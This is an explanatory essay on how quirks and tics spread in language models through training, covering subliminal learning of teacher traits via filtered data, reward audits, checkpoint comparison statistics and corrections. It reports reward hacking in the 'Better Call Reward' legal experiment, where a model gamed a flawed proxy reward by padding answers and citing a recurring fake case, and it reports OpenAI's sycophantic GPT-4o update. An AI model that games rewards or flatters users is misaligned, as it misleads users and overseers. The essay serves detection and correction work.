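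Anthropic's own audit of Opus 5.5 was more systematic, with about 4,000 automated investigations per model. Opus 5.5 had an average sycophancy score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. But the audit looked for excessive praise, agreement and apology, and a model can avoid all three and still overuse words like "robust".

Whether an expression is a tic depends on context, so Wu and colleagues propose measuring both the share of answers that contain it and the share in which human annotators judge it unnecessary. If "robust" appears in 8% of answers about statistics and annotators object to it in 1%, most of those uses are ordinary terminology. Researchers also need to record the date of each test, because a developer can change a model without renaming it. Three days after releasing MiMo-V2.6-Pro, for example, Xiaomi replaced it under the same name to reduce repeated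 tool calls.

OpenAI has made style an explicit goal. On 22 September 2026 it published a note on two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Wu and colleagues, the note uses side-by-side examples to address stock terminology, awkward phrasing and unhelpful detail. OpenAI selected the examples, so they don't show how often either model has these problems in ordinary tasks.

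## Traits that pass through filtered training data

A developer who finds that goblins come up too often in a fine-tuning set can delete every example that mentions one, as OpenAI did with creature words. This keeps the next model from copying the word from those examples, but research on *subliminal learning* has found that a model can pick up a preference from another model's outputs even when those outputs never refer to it.

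### Favourite animals passed on through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues introduced the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Their main experiment works as follows:

1. A system prompt tells a language model, the *teacher*, that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
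4. The researchers fine-tune a *student* on the remaining lists. The student is the same model as the teacher, but without the system prompt.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

After training, the student names owls more often, although the word never appeared in the lists. Other researchers have repeated this with open models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, and the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B which animal it loves. The model named a cat in 8% of answers before training on a cat-loving teacher's numbers and in 42% afterward.

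Fine-tuning on any numbers might shift a model's favourite animal, so the experiment needs a control student whose teacher had no preference. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, included this control for each of five models. They also replaced the numbers with step-by-step solutions to grade-school maths problems, after removing solutions that mentioned the animal or reached a wrong answer. The table shows the change in the probability of naming the teacher's animal, in percentage points, averaged over several animals and over the course of training.

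| Student | Numbers, neutral teacher | Numbers, animal-loving teacher | Solutions, neutral teacher | Solutions, animal-loving teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 | +3.4 | −0.8 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | +9.1 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0 | +0.8 | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +13.3 |

The effect is real, but both increases for Qwen2.5-3B are within the margin of error, as is the increase for Qwen2.5-7B on maths solutions. The maths results matter more for ordinary training because developers reuse solutions like these, and because a filter for the animal's name had already removed the obvious examples.

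Cloud and colleagues also reported transfer through code. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that Python code from a teacher model with a favourite colour shifted a student model's preferences among 30 colours. Cloud and colleagues found that harmful tendencies passed to students too, but Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably reproduce this result in their models.

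### The theorem on a single gradient step

A network uses the same parameters to write numbers and to talk about animals. Suppose the teacher and the student start with identical parameters, and a small change to the teacher's parameters makes it express a preference for owls. The change also slightly alters the numbers it writes. When the student adjusts its parameters to match those numbers, it partly reproduces the teacher's change and also becomes more likely to express that preference.

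Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for one small training step. Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters and θ₀ + εΔ the teacher's parameters, where ε is small and Δ is the direction that most quickly lowers some loss L, such as a failure to prefer owls. Let J describe how the outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJΔ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its parameters move by

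$$\Delta_S = \eta\,\varepsilon\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta$$

and the overlap between the two movements is

$$\Delta \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher and, to a first approximation, can't raise L. This holds for any training inputs, including ones unrelated to owls.

A model with two parameters, u and v, shows how this works. Its liking for owls is u, and the number it writes is u + v. The teacher's u goes up by 1, so its number also goes up by 1. The student is trained only on this number. Since u and v affect the number equally, gradient descent raises each of them by 0.5. The student now matches the teacher's number, and its liking for owls has risen by half as much as the teacher's.

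Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, take the theorem to mean that any data from a teacher with a trait will carry the trait. The proof doesn't show this, because the overlap can be zero or too small to matter. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that nothing passes unless the teacher's change affects its outputs, and that the proof doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned with that change. The theorem also covers only teachers with altered parameters. It doesn't apply to the owl experiment, which used a system prompt and left the parameters unchanged, although Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with fine-tuned teachers.

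Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested subliminal learning over many training steps. Their teacher was a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that played no part in its training. A student with the same starting parameters learned to match only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55.3% of real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

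In 78% of training steps, the student's update had a component in the direction of better digit recognition, but the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.0075, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student still matched the extra outputs just as well. This very slight bias was enough to transfer the skill because it pointed the same way in most steps.

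### Teachers and students with different starting models

In the two-parameter example, suppose the student's number is v − u instead of u + v. To raise this number by 1, gradient descent lowers u by 0.5, which weakens the student's preference for owls. The proof requires a parameter change to affect both models' outputs in the same way, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives this from their identical starting parameters. Cloud and colleagues found that students did not acquire the trait when their base model differed from the teacher's.

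Newer experiments have weakened this condition. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small open models whose makers had varied the initial weights or the order of the training data. For each pairing, they trained many students on numbers generated by a teacher that favored one animal, then counted the students that named that animal with higher probability than every control student did.

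| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia-160M model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (Pythia-160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

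Every pairing produced more successes than chance would explain, so a shared start isn't necessary, but it makes a large difference to the size of the effect. The medians exclude students that failed to beat the controls. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to follow long training that made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

A successor model that continues training from the previous policy is close to the case in the first row, while one built on a freshly pretrained model is closer to the cases in the lower rows, even if the same company made both models.

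### What carries the trait

One early explanation was *token entanglement*. Zur and colleagues found that raising a model's probability of writing "owl" also raised its probability of writing "087", and that prompting it with "087" could make it favour owls. But Schrodi and colleagues showed that transfer continued after they removed such entangled numbers from the data. They traced most of it to *divergence tokens*, the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different things. An owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving one might agree on nearly every digit of a list, except at one point where the first prefers a 4 and the second a 7. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), the five tokens that contributed most in a sequence accounted for about 67% of the measured difference between an owl-loving model and a neutral one.

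In some models, much of the preference can be transferred through how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. The new lists kept 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled numbers between the teacher's lists, transfer in GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply, so the order must have mattered more in that model.

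In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher's system prompt acted much like a *steering vector*, a fixed set of values that researchers add to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in one direction. Fine-tuning gave the student a similar vector. When the researchers cancelled the vector while the teacher was writing its numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared.

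This helps explain why some traits don't pass. Steering never made Qwen favour four of the 16 animals tested (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), and students didn't acquire those preferences either. Blank and colleagues also steered teachers towards styles such as pirate talk and Shakespearean English. A style passed to the student only if steering could reliably produce it, which it couldn't for baby talk or Gen-Z slang.

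The student doesn't always acquire exactly the teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong found that when a teacher favoured emerald, the proportional gain was larger for green than for emerald. In 75% of 900 tests, some other candidate gained more than the teacher's favourite. Amjith and colleagues found that even a teacher told to hate cats could make its students name cats as an animal they love, in 39% of answers, so those students had picked up the topic but not the dislike. For the colour crimson, however, students of a crimson-hating teacher chose it as their favourite only 3% of the time, compared with 65% for students of a crimson-loving one.

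### A fragile effect

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on to the model and leaves the original parameters fixed. They found that transfer was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the parameters. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three larger models. Tang and colleagues did find it with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, so "artifact" is too strong, but LoRA makes the effect easier to produce.

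The system prompt can strongly affect whether a student model shows its teacher's trait. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of answers under that same prompt, but in 0.9% under its usual Qwen prompt.

### Changes that block transfer

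Masking the divergence tokens during training removes most of the transfer, but a developer has to know the trait to find them. Paraphrasing the data has a less predictable effect. Schrodi and colleagues found that it suppressed transfer, while Gisler and colleagues found that transfer could survive faithful paraphrases. Transfer often continued when Yanagisawa and colleagues paraphrased only the instructions around each problem and left the teacher's answers unchanged. If the trait lies in the teacher's small choices, paraphrasing should help only if another model replaces those choices with its own.

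Yanagisawa and colleagues had more success with a KL penalty that holds the student close to its starting model during the first pass through the data and then fades out. The penalty cut the average increase in animal preference from 3.0 points to 0.2 when the training data were numbers, and from 3.3 to 0.9 when they were maths solutions. Students still gained 22.2 points in maths accuracy, compared with 23.0 without the penalty.

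They also tried the penalty on a visible habit. A student model learned from maths solutions written in French by a teacher from a different model family. After ordinary fine-tuning, the student answered English questions in French 74.6% of the time, averaged over training. With the penalty, that rate stayed at its original 5.5%, but maths accuracy reached only 51.8% instead of 59.1%. This is weaker evidence about tics, because a rare word would add far less to the penalty than a change of language. In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, a similar penalty barely helped, lowering accuracy from 55.3% to 49.0%.

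Neither the early KL penalty nor the method of Egan and colleagues requires knowing the trait, although they write that all earlier defences do. Their method fine-tunes separate copies of one model on several kinds of data from the same teacher, then compares the parameter changes. The changes for particular skills should vary between datasets, while a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should add about the same change to each copy. Exaggerating this common part made the model bring up the teacher's favourite animal in unrelated answers, which revealed the trait, and subtracting it suppressed the preference. However, the method always finds some common part, so a person still has to judge whether it is a quirk or a useful skill.

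### Deleting a tic from the training data

Keyword filters work well against direct copying. A filter that removes 95% of the examples that mention goblins, and no other examples, cuts the odds that a training example mentions them by a factor of 20. If the next model starts without the habit and copies its examples faithfully, this would undo about three rounds of growth at δ/β = 1 and take a tic from 2% of examples back to 0.1%.

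Deleting a word from ordinary prose also trains the student to use it less, which doesn't happen in the number experiments. A student trained on thousands of playful explanations that never mention goblins learns that the word is rare in such text. Lists of numbers wouldn't have contained "owl" anyway, so its absence doesn't teach the student to avoid the word. The number experiments therefore probably overstate how easily a deleted word would return.

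A filter misses any word that isn't on its list, and the emerald result suggests that a hidden preference could reappear as one of those words. Filtering "goblin" out of the training data might produce a successor model that mentions imps slightly more often, and counting uses of "goblin" wouldn't detect the change.

Filtering text can also fail when the successor learns from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues tested this with students that wrote their own training text while a bear-loving teacher supplied probabilities for each next token. They screened the text for bears, but bear-related tokens still appeared among the teacher's ten most likely far more often than among the original model's. Excluding 43 animal-name tokens from the training objective sharply reduced the transfer of the preference for bears, and nearly eliminated it when the student was a larger model than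 the teacher. Developers who distil this way should remove unwanted words from the probabilities as well as the text.

A commercial successor is often closely related to the model that wrote its training data, which meets one condition for strong subliminal transfer. Other conditions are less likely to hold. The teachers in most of these experiments were told to think about one animal all the time, whereas a tic may affect one answer in a thousand. Developers also train on text from many sources and often update all the parameters.

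Cloud and colleagues found the effect in commercial models when fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's public service. But no published study seems to have shown a filtered word or phrase returning this way in a model that a company released. Zhao and Zhong leave closed frontier models to future work.

A developer could test whether the goblin habit passes through filtered data by using two teachers that differ only in whether they have the habit. Both teachers would answer the same prompts, and if either answer to a prompt contained a creature word, the developer would delete both. The developer would then train one copy of the successor's base model on each teacher's remaining answers. If the copy trained on the goblin-prone teacher's answers mentioned goblins more often, something other than the deleted words must have carried the habit. Repeating the test with an unrelated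 base model would show whether the effect depended on the teacher and successor starting from the same model.

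## Detecting and correcting growing quirks

Deleting mentions of goblins from a fine-tuning set addresses a habit that an earlier reward already strengthened. Developers can also look for a quirk earlier, in the reward's scores and the rollouts, or later, in each new checkpoint and in the answers users receive. Searching early catches the habit while it is rare, but developers then have less evidence of which habit to look for.

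### Auditing a reward

A reward audit measures a feature's uplift before training can amplify it. The simplest kind takes several answers to the same prompt and subtracts the average score of those without the feature from the average score of those with it. OpenAI's goblin audit worked this way. The method takes little extra work because the answers and scores already exist, but any other differences between the answers also affect the result.

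Editing only the feature and scoring both versions, as in the word-swap test suggested for goblins, avoids this problem. A control group should get equally intrusive edits that don't involve the feature, such as replacing one plain noun with another. Otherwise, if removing a goblin lowers the score only because the edit is clumsy, the reward could appear to depend on goblins.

Editing also takes far fewer answers. Suppose the scores of different answers have a standard deviation of 2, while the score changes caused by edits have a standard deviation of 0.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of 0.1 at the 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 6,300 answers with the feature and 6,300 without it, or about 200 edited pairs.

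But 200 edited pairs are too few to rule out that a reward favors a tic. If β is 0.1, a tic's odds grow by less than 10% a round only if it raises the reward by less than about 0.0095, and detecting an effect that small would take about 22,000 edited pairs. A reward model can score that many automatically, but human raters could hardly do so.

Some features, such as eloquence, are too diffuse to add or remove with a single edit. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used labels for these. They took a public dataset of 160,800 pairs of dialogues, in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful one, and compared an open reward model trained on this dataset with an earlier version that had not seen it. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the dialogues for 19 features. Two were *target features*, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the dataset was supposed to teach. The other 17 were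 *spoiler features*, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a reward model might learn to favour by accident. Revel and colleagues then fitted the regression

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_\tau \beta_\tau\,T_\tau(t) + \varepsilon$$

Here r(t) is the reward for dialogue t, and T_τ(t) is 1 if the dialogue has feature τ and 0 if it doesn't. The baseline α_i is the same for both dialogues in pair i, so it accounts for the effect of the prompt. The coefficient β_τ (unrelated to the KL penalty) is the *feature imprint*, the number of points the feature adds to the reward when the other labelled features stay the same.

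Training on the dataset raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Eloquence still earned a substantial reward of its own. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry rule, an imprint of 0.81 corresponds to winning 69% of comparisons.

A regression like this could help with the goblin audit. In the earlier example, where the reward depended only on playfulness, the word "goblin" had an uplift of 0.6 in matched outputs. Adding a label for playfulness to the regression would reduce that uplift to zero. This works only while some playful answers don't mention goblins, so the audit has to happen before the tic becomes common.

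The results depend on the labels, and Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them. If a feature is missing from the list, the analysis attributes its effect to any listed feature that tends to occur with it. The researchers have no systematic way to find spoiler features, so an auditor would need to suspect goblins before checking for them.

They also used Mistral 7B, a small open model, to change the tone of a random 1% of the pairs while trying to preserve the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Among the features they checked, only changes in sentiment had a significant effect. When the rejected dialogue became more positive, the odds that the reward model would newly disagree with the human choice rose by 12%. This effect is small. The test is also looser than editing one word, because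 a change of tone can alter several things at once.

### Rollouts and fine-tuning data

By the Price equation, a feature becomes more common if it correlates with fitness. In training, fitness is the reward, so a developer can estimate this correlation from logged rollouts. GRPO gives each answer an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the average for its prompt, divided by the standard deviation for that prompt. The average advantage of the answers that mention goblins is a guide to whether training will make the word more or less common. If 100 out of 100,000 rollouts mention goblins, this average has a standard error of about 0.1, so an average of 0.25 would be a clear warning.

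A program can calculate the average advantage for every word using very little compute. However, this average includes the effect of the style around the word, and it can't be calculated for words the policy never produces. Training prompts may also differ from the questions users ask.

For fine-tuning data, comparing the candidate answers with the ones the filter kept can show whether filtering amplifies a quirk. In the earlier example, the filter kept 30 out of 100 goblin answers but only about 20% of the rest. If goblins had no effect on filtering, it would keep 30 or more about one time in 90. A high share of goblins among the candidates suggests that the policy already has the habit, while a rise in that share after filtering suggests that the filter selects for them.

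Counting words in the data can't detect a preference that passes through unrelated text, as in the subliminal learning experiments. It also misses habits that reach the next model through preference data, unless the developer counts words there too.

### How many responses a comparison needs

To compare two checkpoints, a developer gives both the same prompts under the same settings and counts the responses that contain the feature. OpenAI measured a 175% rise in "goblin", which would take a word from 0.1% of responses to 0.275% if it had started at 0.1%. The number of responses needed from each model is approximately

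$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\text{power}})^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. For a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size), the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, and n is about 9,600. The older model would use the word in about 10 of those responses and the newer one in about 26.

This assumes the developer chose the word in advance. Testing 50,000 words at the 5% level could produce up to 2,500 false alarms even if nothing had changed. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The first z value then rises to 4.89.

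| Change in rate | Words tested | Responses per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.275% | One, chosen in advance | 9,600 |
| 0.1% to 0.275% | 20, chosen from a separate sample | 18,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.275% | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.11% | One, chosen in advance | 1,650,000 |

A tic that becomes 10% more common each round is very hard to detect from one round to the next. After ten rounds, though, it is 2.6 times as common, and about 11,000 responses from each model would be enough to detect that increase. Developers should therefore keep old checkpoints and compare each new model with one from many rounds earlier as well as with its predecessor.

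The formula treats responses as independent, but ten responses from one conversation contain less information than ten from separate conversations. Wu and colleagues recommend accounting for this when calculating the uncertainty. They also recommend reporting response length, because if responses double in length and a rare word keeps the same rate per thousand words, the word will appear in almost twice as many responses.

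The tests should also include the system prompts used in training, since some habits appear only under those.

### Tics nobody has named

The 40,000-response test can find a word that nobody suspected. The program counts how many responses from each model contain each word, calculates the change in log-odds, and ranks the words by that change divided by its standard error. Without the division, a word that goes from one response to five would rank above one that goes from 100 to 200, even though the first change could easily be luck.

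Counting two- and three-word phrases as well as single words will catch stock expressions, but it requires many more tests. The lexical measures of Juzek and colleagues add comparisons with human text and the base model, which help show when the overuse of a word began. Wu and colleagues advise finding candidate patterns in one sample and testing them in another, so that a word that tops the list by chance isn't confirmed by the same data.

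Word lists miss habits that don't depend on particular words. For example, a model that keeps raising the stakes of its stories to a cosmic scale may use different words each time. To find such habits, a language model can read outputs from both checkpoints and propose differences. A separate judge then checks each proposal on fresh outputs with the checkpoint labels hidden. Dynalize runs a similar search during training. The results depend on what the reading model flags as a flaw, and a model from the same family may treat the habit as normal.

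Developers can also look for growing quirks with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to describe a language model's internal activations as a combination of many interpretable features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature, for example "threat to the whole planet", by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. To compare two checkpoints, a developer runs the outputs of both through the same language model and ranks the features by how much more often each one appears in the newer checkpoint's outputs.

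This can reveal a shared theme behind different words, but a feature's label is only an interpretation. A habit may also be spread over several features or missing from the set. Testing 50,000 features needs the same correction for multiple comparisons as testing 50,000 words.

Egan and colleagues' method of exaggerating hidden traits could also reveal a habit still too rare to appear in a sample of outputs.

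### Proxy and true reward in legal answers

When questions have known answers, a developer can track the intended trait alongside the proxy reward. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions, using a deliberately flawed reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words but ignored whether the answer was right. They also logged a correctness score, not used in training, that gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The table shows results on 320 held-out questions.

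| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a readable answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct when there was an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length (words) | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |

Accuracy collapsed because the model mostly stopped giving answers. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, and responses were limited to 256 tokens. The reward kept rising for lengths beyond that limit, so responses grew until they averaged 250 tokens over the second half of training, and the answer may have been cut off. Sahoo and Shenk point out that a test with a higher limit would show whether the model had also learned to avoid answering. The 65.7% is weak evidence that its legal ability survived, since it comes from only about 35 answers. On a smaller test set, the trained model answered five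 questions and got one right.

The correctness score barely reflected the problem, because a model that never answers scores about zero on average, as does one that guesses yes or no at random. By the figures in the table, the average score fell only from 0.10 to about 0.04 while accuracy dropped by 43 points. Meanwhile, the proxy reward climbed from about −0.5 to 1.7. A developer watching both scores would have known that the proxy's gains weren't improving correctness, but might have thought the model was merely failing to improve. Tracking the share of responses with a readable answer would have revealed the problem directly.

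Checking accuracy early would have helped too. It fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476, though on only 84 questions. The KL divergence at step 45 was about 0.007, so a developer relying on KL divergence would have seen almost no drift.

Sahoo and Shenk also proposed the *Regret Gap*, the part of the gain in proxy reward that isn't explained by a matching gain in the correctness score. It was about 1.1 by the end of training. To calibrate it, they assumed that the two scores rise together during the first tenth of training, but accuracy fell to 33% in that period. A separate set of answers from before training would be a safer baseline.

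Another of their measures, the *Confidence Theater Score*, rates how lawyerly a response looks on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98, and by then it hardly differed between responses. It depended mostly on length, and longer responses also earned more reward. If a monitor uses the same features as the reward, its score will rise with the reward whether or not the answers improve.

An automatic check on citations also failed. It passed all 12 case names it found in the trained model's responses to the smaller test set, because it only required each party's name to have at least three letters. Five of the 12 were "Boxx v. Long". The reward gave that case no more credit than any other citation, so the name seems to be a tic that spread along with the rewarded habit of citing. Nobody would have thought to search for it, but a ranked list of new phrases could have revealed it.

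### When there is no answer key

Playfulness can't be measured by counting correct answers, so the developer needs a substitute for the true reward that is as independent of the training reward as possible. Raters could compare an early checkpoint with the latest one without knowing which is which, ideally reading 20 answers from each at a time so they can notice repetition. If the training reward keeps rising while the raters' preference for the newer model stays flat, the model is probably learning something they don't value. A judge model from another family is cheaper than raters but may share the reward model's biases.

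Developers can also track variety without deciding which answers are best. Wu and colleagues describe experiments in which rewriting by language models reduced variation in writing complexity by 21 to 50%. A similar fall between checkpoints would suggest that the model's answers are becoming more alike, even if each one reads well.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released the flattering GPT-4o update despite running several kinds of tests. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

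OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the new reward had trained the model to earn. The trial was therefore poorly suited to detecting a problem with the reward. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk.

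Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It now says it will block a release over such concerns even when the quantitative results are good. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to know how many good releases this policy would delay.

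In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Later research supports the view that users' approval can be misleading. Wu and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which people preferred and trusted assistants that validated them, although the validation made them less willing to repair personal conflicts. Wu and colleagues also cite a study in which training models to sound warmer raised error rates on consequential tasks by 10 to 30 percentage points, while standard benchmark scores held steady.

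### Production use, split by setting

Production data include requests that test sets miss, but a quirk's overall rate in these data can change because the model changed or because people use it differently. Suppose 1% of answers under a playful personality mention goblins, compared with 0.01% of all others. If the playful personality's share of answers grows from 2.5% to 7.5%, the overall goblin rate rises 2.4-fold without any change in the model. Measuring the rate separately for each setting avoids this error and can help locate the cause, as it did when OpenAI traced most of its models' goblin mentions to the Nerdy personality.

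Production counts should also be split by product, language, model version and whether memory is on. OpenAI found that memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. By the time a tic is measurable in production counts, users may have copied it into public text, and the next model may already be in training.

### Corrections compared

Which correction to use depends on whether the habit is already in the model's parameters. In the earlier example, a tic rises from 0.1% to 2% of answers in three rounds, with an uplift of 0.1 and β = 0.1. The table gives the tic's predicted rate after each correction, based on the simplified formulas.

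| Correction | Predicted rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the tic's uplift, then continue training | 2% | Leaves the existing habit in place |
| Penalise the tic until its net uplift is −0.3, for one round | 0.1% | Also suppresses legitimate uses |
| Delete 95% of the examples with the tic and train a fresh model on the rest | 0.1% | Misses related words |
| Restart from the original model with a corrected reward | 0.1% | Loses later improvements |
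| Double the KL penalty and keep the reward | 3.3% after the next round, instead of 5.3% | Also slows wanted changes |
| Add an instruction to the system prompt | 2% without the instruction | Leaves the parameters unchanged |

Correcting the reward addresses the cause most directly, but the correction has to be large enough. Under the legal reward, the short answer "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while responses late in training averaged about 1.0. Sahoo and Shenk calculate that a bonus for correct answers would have to exceed about 2 points for a short correct answer to match those late responses. They also suggest putting the answer first and capping the length reward, but they tested none of these changes. Foresighted policy optimisation also corrects the reward, by lowering the scores of outputs that the reward model seems to overrate.

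Removing the reward and restarting from a clean model work well together, but if the new model will learn from the old one's answers, the developer also has to filter those answers.

Changing the prompt is the fastest correction. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update on 24 and 25 April 2025, then changed the system prompt late on the 27th to limit the harm. The next day it began returning to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because that version was still available and flattered users less. In the goblin episode, by contrast, several successive models had the habit, so going back one version would not have removed it.

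Xiaomi faced a similar choice in September 2026, when its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model, released on the 22nd, sometimes repeated the same tool call (a request to another program, such as a search engine). According to Wu and colleagues, Xiaomi replaced the model on the 25th with a version that repeated calls less, kept the same name, and published an explanation two days later. Xiaomi counted a response as repetitive if it contained calls to the same tool with identical inputs. This definition misses repeats spread over several turns and calls that differ slightly, and it doesn't measure repeated wording. Repetition rates also varied with the software that ran the model, so a test in one setup could have underestimated the problem.

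A documentation page for Kimi, another company's model, recommends correcting the same fault through the prompt. The developer's software adds a reminder after three identical calls in a row, and stronger ones after five and eight. The page advises doing this only if the calls have produced no progress, because a repeated call can be legitimate. This works without retraining, but every developer who uses the model has to set it up.

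Replacing a model can also have effects the developer didn't intend. Xiaomi reported that an earlier update to its MiMo-V2-Flash model, also released under an unchanged name, made responses 14 to 30% shorter on four benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 91.1% on one set of competition maths problems and from 94.2% to 92.9% on another, while scores on the other two benchmarks rose slightly.

### Pressure on unmeasured habits

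The common objection that penalising one tic only makes another grow in its place holds once such tics are common, but hardly at all while they are rare. Suppose a reward favours any creature metaphor, an answer contains at most one, and goblins start in 0.1% of answers and imps in 0.05%. With δ/β = 1 for both, imps are in just under 1.0% of answers after three rounds, whether or not a penalty has cancelled the goblins' uplift. After ten rounds, imps are in 32% of answers without the penalty and 92% with it. Imps grow even without the penalty because the reward favours them too.

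A developer should run the edit test on several related words before choosing a penalty. If the reward favoured only the word "goblin", penalising it wouldn't make the model switch to "imp", but the model may switch if the reward also favours similar words.

The best evidence for the objection comes from the counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, in which one correction to the reward model led to habits they describe as mostly different from the old ones. This evidence is weaker because the old and new habits overlapped, so some of the original pressure had probably survived.

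The same experiment is also evidence against the strongest version of the objection. Dynalize's changing penalties improved the judges' ratings of quality, so any replacement habits did less damage than the originals, at least by those ratings. In the meta-rewarding experiment, controlling length kept answers from growing while the length-controlled win rate rose. Neither result rules out replacement habits that the judges didn't notice.

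To test directly for displacement, where new habits replace a penalised one, researchers could train several copies of a model with the same reward, penalise one tic in half of them, and then run an open-ended search for habits in all of them. If the penalised copies had more new habits than the others, that would show displacement, and blind ratings of both groups could show whether it affected the quality of the writing.
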